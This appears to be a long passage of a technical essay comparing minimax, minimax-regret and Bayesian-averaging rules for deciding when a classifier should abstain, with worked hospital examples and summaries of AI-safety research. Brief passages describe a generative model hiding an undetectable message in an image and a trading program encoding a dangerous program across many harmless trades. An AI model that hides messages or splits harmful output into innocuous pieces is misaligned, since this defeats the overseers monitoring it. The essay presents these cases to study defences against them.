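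A hospital with a few thousand of its own patients on file could therefore ignore the teams' forecasts. But the method assumes that the training labels are correct and that the true rule belongs to the chosen family, and Kalai and Kanade leave the general case with noisy labels open. A hospital that has to set its policy before the first patient arrives also cannot use the method.

### The rule with several predictors

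Taylor's post does not contain the extension that follows, which is worked out here by applying her steps to each predictor. With predictors p₁, …, pₙ, one of them accurate, Nature chooses both the accurate predictor and the cost function. The minimax policy attains

min over π of maxᵢ [ k(1 − Σₓ pᵢ(x)π(x)) + maxₓ pᵢ(x)π(x)/p_train(x) ].

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the family of distributions over which a decision-maker takes the worst case an "ambiguity set". Here the ambiguity set is the list of predictors, and the unknown costs add more uncertainty.

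The problem looks awkward because it has a maximum inside a maximum, but it is still a linear programme. Introduce a number dᵢ for each predictor and a bound v on the overall cost. Then make v as small as possible subject to

k(1 − Σₓ pᵢ(x)π(x)) + dᵢ ≤ v for every predictor i,

pᵢ(x)π(x) ≤ dᵢ p_train(x) for every predictor i and case x,

and 0 ≤ π(x) ≤ 1. Each of these conditions is linear in the unknowns π(x), dᵢ and v. The second line makes dᵢ at least as large as the inner maximum, and minimising v leaves no reason to make it larger than necessary. With 1,000 kinds of case and ten predictors, there are 1,011 unknowns and about 10,000 constraints.

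Once the dᵢ are fixed, raising any π(x) lowers the cost under every predictor that expects case x. The solution therefore has the form

π(x) = min(1, minᵢ dᵢ p_train(x)/pᵢ(x)).

The policy uses the classifier on a case only as often as the most restrictive predictor allows, so adding one wild forecast to the set can make the policy abstain often.

### An example where ignorance costs nothing

Suppose that injuries made up 80 per cent of the old records, fevers 10 per cent and rashes 10 per cent, and that k = 4. One team forecasts that half of the new hospital's patients will have injuries and half will have fevers. A second team forecasts that half will have injuries and half will have rashes.

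| Distribution | Injuries | Fevers | Rashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_train | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p₁, fever forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| p₂, rash forecast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the fever forecast alone, the policy stops abstaining on injuries when d reaches 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. d stops there because only fevers remain restricted, and they are a tenth of the old records. The policy uses the classifier on every injury and on 0.625 × 0.1/0.5 = 1/8 of the fevers. It abstains on the other seven-eighths of the fevers, or 43.75 per cent of all patients, for a loss of 4 × 0.4375 = 1.75. Adding d gives a worst expected loss of 2.375.

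The fever forecast predicts no rashes, so it does not determine what to do about them. Similarly, the rash forecast does not determine what to do about fevers, but under it the hospital should use the classifier on every injury and an eighth of the rashes. The policy π = (1, 1/8, 1/8) meets the requirements of both forecasts. Its worst cost is 2.375 whichever forecast is accurate, and knowing which one is accurate would not lower it.

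A hospital that blended the forecasts equally would instead plan for 50 per cent injuries, 25 per cent fevers and 25 per cent rashes. Taylor's rule again gives d = 0.625, but each unusual complaint now looks half as common, so the policy uses the classifier on it twice as often, with π = (1, 1/4, 1/4). The calculated worst cost is 4 × 0.375 + 0.625 = 2.125. But if the fever forecast is accurate, half the patients have fevers and the classifier handles a quarter of those. If c is 10 for fevers, the expected cost is 4 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The same can happen with rashes if the rash forecast is accurate.

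### Can the costs depend on which forecast is accurate?

The blended figure of 2.125 is correct as an average over the two forecasts if the same cost function applies whichever forecast is accurate. Suppose c is 10 for fevers and zero otherwise. The blended policy's cost is then 2.75 under the fever forecast and 1.5 under the rash forecast, where no fevers arrive, for an average of 2.125. No other cost function within the budget gives a higher average.

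If c may vary with the accurate predictor, Nature can make fevers costly when fevers arrive and rashes costly when rashes arrive. The blended policy then has a cost of 2.75 in either case. The minimax policy is the same whether or not c may vary in this way, because the minimax rule evaluates each pair of predictor and cost function separately.

| Policy | Worst cost under either forecast | Worst even average, one c for both forecasts | Worst even average, c may vary |
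|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, π = (1, 1/8, 1/8) | 2.375 | 2.375 | 2.375 |
| Blended, π = (1, 1/4, 1/4) | 2.75 | 2.125 | 2.75 |

Taylor's derivation already assumes that c(x) is the same at the old and new hospitals, since otherwise the old records would put no limit on it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the corresponding standard assumption, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the rule for labelling them does not. The costs and the accurate forecast can still be linked under this assumption. Suppose a neighbouring hospital uses the same classifier, and the patients the classifier sorts wrongly there come to the new hospital instead. Many fevers will then arrive if the classifier is bad at fevers, and many rashes if it is bad at rashes. Spammers create the same link when they send more of whatever a filter fails to catch.

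If patients' complaints are unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses, doubt about the forecast lowers the calculated worst-case average. It is 2.375 for a hospital certain of the fever forecast, but 2.125 for one that gives that forecast any probability from 1/8 to 7/8, because a single cost function cannot concentrate the harm on both fevers and rashes. A planner needs a reason to think the complaints and weaknesses are unrelated before relying on the lower figure.

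### An example where the policy has to compromise

In the next example, injuries make up 90 per cent of the old records and fevers 10 per cent. Forecast p₁ is that the new hospital will have the same mix, and forecast p₂ is that half its patients will have fevers. The loss from abstaining is again 4. Every policy in the table uses the classifier on all injuries, so the policies differ only in how often they use it on fevers.

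| Share of fevers left to the classifier | Worst cost if p₁ is accurate | Worst cost if p₂ is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.556 |
| 1/9 (minimax) | 1.356 | 2.333 |
| 7/27 (blended) | 1.296 | 2.778 |
| All | 1 | 5 |

If t is the share of fevers left to the classifier, the worst cost under p₁ is 1.4 − 0.4t. This falls as t rises, so a hospital sure of p₁ would never abstain. Under p₂ the worst cost is 2 − 2t plus the larger of 0.556 and 5t. This total falls until t reaches 1/9 and then rises. It is higher than the worst cost under p₁ at every t, so p₂ alone determines the minimax policy, as forecast B did for the hospital's original three options.

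Blending the forecasts gives an expected 30 per cent of fevers, and Taylor's rule then leaves 7/27 of them, or about 26 per cent, to the classifier. Compared with minimax, the blended policy does 0.06 better if p₁ is accurate and 0.44 worse if p₂ is. Not knowing which forecast is accurate worsens the result here because the two forecasts imply different treatment for the same patients, whereas in the previous example they affected the treatment of different patients.

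### Limits of the rule

Taylor found it "somewhat worrying" that the system has some chance of using the classifier on every point. Strictly, this applies only to cases that had a nonzero probability in training, but those may include very strange ones. In her post, she imagines a system trained on ordinary moral problems having to judge whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces. The formula allows some use of the classifier even there because Nature's budget is limited. In the example with injuries, fevers and rashes, leaving up to an eighth of the fevers to the classifier doesn't increase the worst harm it can do, since Nature can do as much damage by making it harmful to use the classifier on injuries. Taylor thinks that adversarial assumptions justify this randomness but that it still points to a flaw in the approach.

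If the hospital sent every fever and rash case to a clinician, its worst-case loss in that example would rise from 2.375 to 2.625. Kalai and Kanade also let the classifier abstain at random because this may lower the loss slightly.

Time stamps cause a different problem because they make every new patient differ from every old one, so the system almost always abstains. Exact home addresses would have much the same effect. Deleting such details solves the problem only if they don't affect the loss from using the classifier, and somebody has to judge whether they do before the rule can run.

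The rule for a single case extends to a long run of cases if the total cost is the sum of the individual costs. Taylor replaces p_test(x) with the number of times x is expected to appear in the whole run, and makes the same substitution for each predictor in a list. But the total cost is not always a simple sum. A ward might cope with one wrongly sorted patient a night but be overwhelmed by ten. In Taylor's extreme example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and later runs the record as software. Each trade is harmless on its own, but a million of them could encode a dangerous program.

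The analysis also assumes that earlier decisions don't affect later cases, which is false if patients whom the classifier sends home come back sicker. And it counts the clinician's decision only as an expense, although the system could also learn from it.

### When nobody knows the ratios

We can calculate pᵢ(x)/p_train(x) when there are three complaints, but we have to estimate it for photographs or written questions. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a question-answering system that must answer at least a set share of new questions while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. Without the minimum share, the system could meet the error limit by abstaining on nearly every question. The researchers prove that if we know only that the ratios stay below some bound, then in some cases no amount of data is enough to certify both requirements.

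They also ran an audit over 1,024 settings. A method given the exact ratios certified 583 of them, while one that estimated the ratios, assuming that the shift acts only through groups fixed in advance, certified 8. Neither gave a false certificate. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the estimating method certified nothing. The accuracy guarantee avoids this difficulty by supplying n complete sets of ratios, one of which is right, but most of the work is then finding predictors good enough to justify the guarantee.

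### When the predictors disagree about the answer

The forecasts so far have all been of the inputs. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), several generative models each give a distribution for the answer instead. Some of the models are safe, but nobody knows which, and inspecting their outputs may not reveal it. For example, a picture of a horse can carry a hidden message that no examination would detect, but the model that hid the message gives that picture a much higher probability than the other models do.

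One algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and computes the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of them all, where s is the number of models assumed safe. If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. A larger R makes abstention less likely but weakens this guarantee.

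If we assume that only one model is safe, as we would for the accuracy guarantee, then s = 1. Suppose one model splits its probability equally between answers X and Y, and another between X and Z. The algorithm always accepts X and never accepts Y or Z. Each attempt produces X half the time, so with R = 3 the algorithm answers X with probability 7/8 and abstains with probability 1/8. Picking a model at random and using its answer would produce Y or Z half the time.

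This protection depends on overlap between the two models' answers. If the models had no answer in common, the algorithm would always abstain, even if both were safe. Kalai and colleagues consider this a crucial limitation because earlier experiments found that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

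## What does pessimism cost compared with Bayesian averaging?

Bayesian averaging chooses the policy with the lowest weighted average loss, so the hospital's choice depends on w, the weight it gives to forecast A. In the first table, the classifier loses 1 point per patient under A and 9 under B, while the nurses lose 5.5 under either. Averaging therefore chooses the nurses when w is at most 1/4, the clinician's checks when w is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the classifier when w is above 1/2.

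Suppose the managers think A is more likely and set w = 0.7. The classifier's average loss is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the checks and 5.5 for the nurses. The managers would therefore choose the classifier under averaging, but still choose the nurses under the minimax rule. Pessimism thus raises the average loss by 5.5 − 3.4 = 2.1 points per patient.

The difference of 2.1 is an average over the two forecasts, and the hospital will never see it because only one forecast is accurate. If A is accurate, relying on the nurses loses 4.5 points more per patient than relying on the classifier. If B is accurate, it loses 3.5 points less. The weighted average is 0.7 × 4.5 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.1.

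For other weights, pessimism does as well as Bayesian averaging when w is at most 1/4. It does worse by 2w − 0.5 when w is between 1/4 and 1/2, and by 8w − 3.5 when w is above 1/2.

| Weight on A | Bayesian choice | Its average loss | Cost of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nurses | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Checks | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | Checks or classifier | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Classifier | 3.4 | 2.1 |
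| 0.9 | Classifier | 1.8 | 3.7 |

So pessimism costs little while B remains a serious possibility, and a lot once B becomes unlikely.

### Where the weights come from

A minimax policy is also a Bayesian policy for the least favourable weights, so two managers who agree on the table but follow different rules act as if they disagreed only about w. The minimax rule takes its weights from the losses. If the nurses' loss rose from 5.5 to 5.8, the top of the least favourable range would fall from 1/4 to 0.1, even though nobody had learned anything about the forecasts.

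The weights for averaging can be based on evidence. By Bayes' rule, each predictor's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose both teams had used the same methods to forecast outcomes for patients at another new hospital, and A's team had given what happened there three times the probability that B's team had. If one team's method is right for both hospitals, equal starting weights become 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. Ignoring this record would lose 8 × 0.75 − 3.5 = 2.5 points per patient.

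The weights need not be exact. A hospital that sets w = 0.7 will use the classifier, which beats the nurses on average as long as the right weight is above 7/16, or about 0.44. Watson and Holmes quote Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, as calling any opinion "only vaguely acceptable" and recommending that people examine what happens when the initial opinion changes within reason. The hospital makes the same choice for any weight from 0.6 to 0.8. The choice switches from the checks to the classifier between 0.45 and 0.55, but in that range the two differ by at most 0.3 points.

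### The case for averaging

If the weights are right, averaging is optimal because it picks the policy with the lowest average loss. Suppose a health authority opens 100 hospitals of the same size, each with its own pair of forecasts like A and B, and the optimistic forecast turns out to be accurate at 70 of them. If all 100 hospitals use the classifier, their losses per patient add up to 70 × 1 + 30 × 9 = 340 points. If they all use nurses, the total is 550.

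Averaging also gives the best forecast in a precise sense. Write M for the blend Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ. The relative entropy D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) measures how much worse Q predicts than P when P is accurate. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, give a proof that amounts, for a list of predictors, to the identity

Σᵢ wᵢ D(Pᵢ‖Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ D(Pᵢ‖M) + D(M‖Q).

The first term on the right does not depend on Q, and the second is zero only if Q is the blend. With even weights, the hospital's blend has an average shortfall of 0.17 bits per patient, compared with 0.50 bits for forecast A alone.

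### The case for minimax

These results assume that the weights are right, and the hospital may have no record to base them on. Equal weights would still depend on how we count the predictors. If the team behind forecast A split into two teams that both kept the same forecast, equal weights on the three teams would raise A's share from 1/2 to 2/3. The hospital would go from a tie between the checks and the classifier to a clear preference for the classifier, whereas duplicate forecasts don't affect the minimax rule.

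Averaging can also let a majority outvote the one accurate predictor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well, but only one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging their estimates of harm gives each member equal weight, which works if the majority agrees with that member. To be certain that the true probability of harm is below a limit, the committee has to check the highest estimate. Suppose seven of eight members put the chance of harm from some action at 0.1 per cent and the eighth puts it at 40 per cent. The average is 5.1 per cent, so a committee with a limit of 10 per cent would approve the action if it used the average and reject it if it used the highest estimate.

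Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that pessimism can lead to overcaution, because some theories that fit the data may treat harmless actions as harmful. They list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and propose correcting for how plausible each theory is, which reintroduces the weights used in Bayesian averaging.

Irreversible losses are another common reason for pessimism. The loss table should account for some of this concern. If wrongly sorting many patients under forecast B would force the hospital to close, the classifier's loss there should perhaps be 30 points instead of 9. Its average loss at w = 0.7 would then be 9.7, and a Bayesian would choose the checks. But a closed hospital cannot learn from the outcome and correct its weights, so a mistake about the weights is also irreversible, and averaging has no separate safeguard against it.

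The weights matter even more when a designer searches many policies for the one with the lowest average loss, because the search will favour policies whose harm falls under predictors with too little weight. Suppose eight predictors have equal weights and the current policy loses 20 points under each. The designer can make up to twenty changes, each of which lowers the loss by 1 point under seven predictors and raises it by 5 under the eighth. Each change lowers the average loss by a quarter of a point, so a designer who uses averaging accepts all twenty. The policy then loses nothing under seven predictors and 120 points under the eighth. A designer who uses minimax would have rejected the first change, because it raises the worst-case loss from 20 to 25.

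### What averaging guarantees when the weights are wrong

The designer could not have pushed the loss under the eighth predictor above 120 points without raising the average above 15. If the accurate predictor P has weight w in the blend M, then for every event E,

M(E) ≥ w P(E),

because M(E) is the sum of w P(E) and the other predictors' contributions. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, the proof needs only that none of those contributions is negative. It follows that the true probability of any event is at most 1/w times the blend's estimate. If the loss in each case is also never negative, summing over cases gives

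L(π, P) ≤ L(π, M)/w.

With eight equal weights, an average loss of 15 points means a true loss of at most 8 × 15 = 120, which is the loss the designer reached. The inequality holds for every policy, so no search can find an exception. It requires only that the accurate predictor has some weight; w need not be a well-judged probability.

The inequality also limits how much worse Bayesian averaging can do than minimax. The Bayesian policy's average loss never exceeds the minimax guarantee, so with n equally weighted predictors it loses at most n times that guarantee under whichever predictor is accurate. For the hospital, this limit is 11 points per patient. The checks and the classifier have the same average loss at even weights, and their actual worst cases are 6 and 9 points.

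Losses must be non-negative because otherwise a gain under one predictor can hide a loss under another. With equal weights, an action that gains 10 points under A and loses 10 under B has an average loss of zero, and multiplying that average by any number still gives zero, so the loss under B stays hidden. A decision-maker can avoid this by measuring harm separately from benefit.

This inequality is a poor safety check if we can see every predictor's estimate. For the committee of eight, it limits the true chance of harm to eight times the average of about 5.1 per cent, or 40.7 per cent, while the highest estimate limits it to 40 per cent. With equal weights, n times the average is the sum of the estimates, which is never smaller than the largest of them. The inequality is more useful when only the blend is available, for instance because a single model produces an averaged estimate.

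Updating the weights can weaken the guarantee, since misleading evidence may lower the weight on the accurate predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that this weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value, because its inverse does not rise on average if the data come from the accurate predictor. They compare the inverse to a share price that is not expected to rise. Such a price has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever rising twentyfold, since otherwise an investor could expect a profit from buying now and selling at that point. With a starting weight of 1/8 and δ = 0.05, the weight always stays at or above 1/160 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Even then, the blend may understate the probability of harm by a factor of up to 160, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the resulting upper bound on that probability can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative.

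### A fixed number of bits

The guarantee is much better for forecasts scored by logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Apply M(E) ≥ w P(E) to a whole sequence of observations x₁, …, x_T and take logarithms:

−log M(x₁, …, x_T) ≤ −log P(x₁, …, x_T) + log(1/w).

However long the sequence, the Bayesian average's total log loss exceeds the accurate predictor's by at most log(1/w), where w is the accurate predictor's initial weight. For eight equally weighted predictors, the bound is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

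This works because M blends predictions of the whole sequence. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains that this is the same as averaging the forecasts of each new observation, with weights updated by the earlier ones. A hospital that kept even weights on A and B forever would expect 25 per cent of patients to be unfamiliar every day. If A were accurate, the hospital's excess loss would be about 0.21 bits per patient, or 208 bits over 1,000 patients. With updating, the total excess loss is at most 1 bit.

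Hospitals care about harm, not bits, so it matters whether the result extends to other losses. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves such a result for repeated decisions that each lose between 0 and 1. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows the accurate predictor and acts on it. Acting on the blend adds at most

D + √(4LD + D²), with D = ln(1/w).

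Hutter bounds how much more loss Bayesian averaging incurs than a decision-maker who knows the true distribution. The bound depends on L, the informed decision-maker's expected total loss, and D, the natural log of one over the true distribution's prior weight. With eight equally weighted distributions, D is about 2.08. If L is 100, the excess is at most 31, or 31 per cent. If L is 10,000, it is at most 291, or under 3 per cent. The bound assumes that the set contains the true distribution and that the decision-maker's actions do not affect what comes next.

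A small total excess loss can still include a disaster, because all of it may occur on one day. The two guarantees also differ greatly when the accurate predictor's starting weight is small. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in an enormous list, the blend's excess logarithmic loss is at most 100 bits, which is negligible over a million forecasts. But the blend's estimate of the chance of harm could be too low by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which makes it worthless as a safety check. Only the first guarantee applies to a hospital that sets one policy on the opening day and never revises it.

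### The grain of truth

Jessica Taylor used the same inequality as an assumption about a system's beliefs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, she considers a system that has to label inputs as 0 or 1. The system starts with a prior Q, which gives a probability to each labelling rule f. Q is wrong in some way, and the right prior P is unknown. Taylor wants the system to do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start.

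Without some link between Q and P, little can be guaranteed. Taylor therefore adds what she calls a grain-of-truth assumption: for some number k and every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

Subtracting P(f)/k from each Q(f) leaves no negative values, so the remainder can be rescaled into another distribution R, giving Q = (1/k)P + (1 − 1/k)R. The system's prior Q is therefore a mixture that gives the right prior P weight 1/k. As Taylor puts it, "one of the components is right", and the system doesn't know which. A set of n equally weighted predictors that satisfies the accuracy guarantee meets this condition with k = n.

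The grain-of-truth assumption is weaker than the accuracy guarantee in two ways. It doesn't require anyone to be able to list the components, and it holds even if the truth is a blend of the n predictors, in which case the accuracy guarantee is false. Each predictor's share of the truth is at most 1, and its share of the equal blend is 1/n, so the equal blend gives every event at least 1/n of its true probability.

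Taylor reported that the work was unfinished. Initial results suggested that a system could do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as online supervised learning, where it labels examples one at a time and learns from the answers.

### Averaging answers instead of losses

So far the hospital has averaged losses or probabilities. Developers who combine trained models often average the models' answers instead, with the same weights for every case. This can fail badly even if each model is perfect on the kind of data it was trained on.

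Suppose a new hospital will take over the patients of two clinics. One clinic saw only injuries, all of them urgent, and its software gives every patient an urgency score of 1. The other saw only rashes, none of them urgent, and its software gives every patient a score of 0. Neither program has made a mistake at its own clinic. Half of the new hospital's patients will have injuries and half will have rashes. If the hospital gives the first program weight z and the second weight 1 − z, the blended score is z for every patient. That score is off by 1 − z for injuries and by z for rashes, so the average error is 1/2 for any z.

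Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, use an abstract version of this example from 2008 and propose a remedy, the distribution-weighted combination. Let Dᵢ(x) be the probability of case x at source i, hᵢ(x) the answer of the model trained there, and λᵢ the share of new cases that resemble source i. The combined answer is

h(x) = Σᵢ λᵢDᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) / Σⱼ λⱼDⱼ(x).

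The weight on model i is, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient like x comes from source i. An injured patient has probability zero under the rash clinic's distribution, so the injury program gets all the weight and the combined error is zero. The fixed blend fails because it ignores the patient's complaint, which is evidence about the source.

Mansour and colleagues assume that the new cases are a mixture of the sources in proportions λᵢ, and that each model has an average loss of at most ε on its own source. If the loss is convex in the answer, the combined answer's loss on case x is at most the weighted average of the models' losses. Multiplying by the frequency of x cancels the denominator of the weights, and summing over cases gives Σᵢ λᵢ L(Dᵢ, hᵢ), which is at most ε.

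If nobody knows the shares λᵢ, the hospital can put equal shares in the formula, but the factor 1/w then returns. The combined model's loss is at most ε on an equal mixture of n sources, and each source makes up 1/n of that mixture, so the model's loss on any single source is at most nε. Mansour and colleagues prove that the loss can actually grow with n in this way, but also that better weights exist. For a given correct labelling, some weights make the losses on all the sources nearly equal. The loss on the mixture with those weights is at most about ε, so it is at most about ε on every source and therefore on every mixture of them. If the correct labelling could be any that is consistent with the models' known losses, the guaranteed bound rises to 3ε.

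The 2008 paper proved that such weights exist but didn't give a way to find them. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, supplied an algorithm that searches for weights at which the losses are equal. They also showed that under logarithmic loss, with n sources and a model for each that is perfect on its own source, the best fixed blend can lose log n on every case. For eight sources this is 3 bits per case, whereas the updated blend in the previous calculation lost at most 3 bits in total.

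In one experiment, Hoffman and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, then tested combinations of the networks on each collection and on mixtures of the collections. An equal blend averaged 84.0 per cent accuracy, while the distribution-weighted combination averaged 94.7 per cent. A single network trained on all the data reached 94.6 per cent. The distribution-weighted combination needed estimates of the three input distributions and 200 labelled images from each collection, but no retraining.

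The method depends on the sources having different input distributions. If injuries and rashes were equally common at both clinics and the clinics disagreed only about which were urgent, Dᵢ(x) would be the same for both, and the formula would reduce to a fixed blend. Reweighting by patient also cannot help the hospital in the first table, because its staff cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart.

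## Are there less pessimistic rules that still protect?

The minimax regret rule needs no weights on the predictors, and unlike the minimax rule it takes account of forecast A at the hospital. The regret of a policy under a predictor is its expected loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy achieves under that predictor:

R(π, Pᵢ) = L(π, Pᵢ) − min over π′ of L(π′, Pᵢ).

The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. At the hospital, the smallest loss is 1 point under A, from the classifier, and 5.5 points under B, from the nurses. Subtracting each of these from its own column of losses gives the regrets.

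| Policy | Regret if A is accurate | Regret if B is accurate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the classifier | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Have a clinician check every output | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Switch the classifier off | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Of the three fixed options, the clinician's checks have the smallest worst-case regret, but choosing randomly between the checks and the classifier can lower it further. If the hospital uses the classifier with probability p and the checks otherwise, its regret is 3(1 − p) under A and 0.5 + 3p under B. Both equal 1.75 at p = 5/12. No policy has a lower worst-case regret. With the forecasts weighted equally, the average regret is 1.75 for the classifier and the checks and 2.25 for the nurses, so any policy averages at least 1.75 and must have a regret of at least 1.75 under at least one forecast.

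The lottery's expected loss is 2.75 points under A and 7.25 under B. The minimax policy, using the nurses, loses 5.5 under both. By using the lottery, the hospital accepts 1.75 more points of expected loss if B is accurate to save 2.75 if A is.

A limit on regret also limits how much more a policy loses on average than the Bayesian policy. Under each forecast, the Bayesian policy can do no better than the best policy for that forecast, so the lottery's average loss is at most 1.75 points above the Bayesian one, whatever the weights. For the nurses, the excess reaches 4.5 points when A is certain. With a weight of w = 0.7 on A, the average loss is 4.1 points for the lottery, 3.4 for the Bayesian choice and 5.5 for the nurses.

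### Losses that no policy can avoid

Suppose forecast A also included an ice storm that would add 10 points to every patient's loss whatever the hospital did. The losses under A would become 11, 14 and 15.5, and the minimax choice would change from the nurses to the classifier, because 11 would be the smallest worst-case loss. Yet the storm gives the hospital no reason to prefer one option to another. The regrets stay the same, since the 10 points cancel when one loss is subtracted from another.

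Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that random noise can have the same effect as the storm. In their example, a coin lands heads with an unknown probability μ between 1/2 and 1. A forecaster names a number f and loses the squared difference between f and the result, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected loss is

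(f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The second term is noise that no forecast can remove, and it is largest for a fair coin. The minimax forecast is f = 1/2, the best forecast for that coin. If the coin always lands heads, this forecast has a regret of 1/4. The minimax regret forecast is f = 3/4, the midpoint of the range. Its regret is never more than 1/16, but its worst expected loss is 5/16, compared with 1/4 for the minimax forecast. Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge that the minimax forecast has the smaller regret for coins with μ below 5/8.

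They also give a case where they think the minimax rule arguably makes the better choice. A learner must pick one of three prediction rules and will face one of two distributions. The table uses 0.01 for a small constant in their example.

| Rule | Loss under the first distribution | Loss under the second | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

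Minimax regret selects f₂, whose loss is 0.01 lower than that of f₃ under the first distribution but 0.5 higher under the second. The minimax rule selects f₃. Minimax regret errs here because f₁ has a perfect score under the first distribution, which gives both f₂ and f₃ high regret there. Agarwal and Zhang expect such cases when the best rule for each distribution differs greatly from the others, perhaps because it overfits, or learns accidents of the data.

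The example depends on the learner having to choose a single rule. Picking f₁ with probability 0.46 and f₃ otherwise gives an expected loss of about 0.28 under the first distribution and 0.68 under the second. Both losses are lower than f₂'s, and the largest regret is only 0.28, so a learner who can randomize would never choose f₂.

A learner with only a sample of n training cases must estimate regret. Agarwal and Zhang assume that no candidate test distribution makes any case more than c times as common as in training. Their method then learns a rule whose largest regret across those distributions exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount on the order of c/√n. For squared loss and a convex set of prediction rules, the excess shrinks to the order of c/n. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of distributions.

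### When the set is a neighbourhood

Many researchers replace the list of predictors with every distribution within some distance of a reference forecast. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) shows how the minimax rule can be overcautious in this setting. In its example, a newsvendor buys papers at 0.1 each and sells them at 2. The reference forecast of demand is a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A vendor who trusts a sample from this forecast orders about 117 papers, while one who applies the minimax rule to a neighbourhood of the forecast orders about 112. Ordering less saves little, because an unsold paper costs 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9. The larger order earns more under most of the bell curves in the neighbourhood, and its advantage under those is bigger than its disadvantage under the others.

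Minimax regret sometimes recommends the same policy as the reference forecast. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that this is true for strictly convex quadratic losses, however large the neighbourhood. For example, when guessing a number under squared error, the regret is the squared distance between the guess and the true mean. If the possible means extend equally far on both sides of the reference mean, guessing the reference mean minimises the largest regret, and the reference forecast already recommends that guess.

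Linear regression behaves differently because its coefficients multiply the inputs. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, find that when the observed data and the test distribution lie within a distance ε of each other, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is on the order of κε². This distance is roughly how far, in root-mean-square terms, the data points of one distribution must move to match the other. The number κ measures how hard the problem is. It rises with the size of the true coefficients and with the noise relative to how much the inputs vary in their least variable direction.

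Minimax regret always attains this rate, up to a constant factor. The minimax rule attains it if the noise is concentrated in a few directions, as it must be when the regression predicts only a few quantities. If the noise is spread over many directions, the minimax rule can do much worse. When κ is at least 2 and there are at least as many inputs as outputs, its worst-case regret exceeds the best rate by a factor of about √m, where m is the number of outputs. The noise adds the same amount to the loss of every set of coefficients, so it cancels out of the regret, but it still changes which coefficients have the smallest worst-case loss. Ordinary least squares, which fits the observed data, can have unlimited regret.

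In simulations with the correct ε, the minimax rule's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of variables. Regret stayed level for the minimax regret rule and for a method that needs less computation, least squares with a penalty on the largest factor by which the coefficients can stretch an input. With 400 variables, the penalized method did best when ε was set too small, and minimax regret did best at most of the larger settings. When ε was far too large, ordinary least squares beat all three.

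Nietert and Kuhn rank the methods by worst-case regret, which favours minimax regret because that method minimises it. A planner who must keep the loss itself below some level could still prefer the minimax rule. For very small ε, all four methods come within a constant factor of the best rate.

Worst regret is also much easier to compute over a list of predictors than over a neighbourhood. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that calculating a policy's worst regret over a neighbourhood is NP-hard even for losses made of straight-line pieces, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. With a list, the hospital finds the smallest loss under each predictor, subtracts it from the policy's loss under that predictor, and solves the same kind of linear programme as for the minimax rule.

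### Removing an option that nobody uses

The main objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on a third that it never selects. The best lottery at the hospital never uses the nurses, but it changes if they become unavailable. The smallest loss under B is then 6 points, from the checks, so the regret under B falls to 3 for the classifier and to zero for the checks. The best lottery now uses the classifier with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, even though the classifier, the checks and the forecasts are the same as before.

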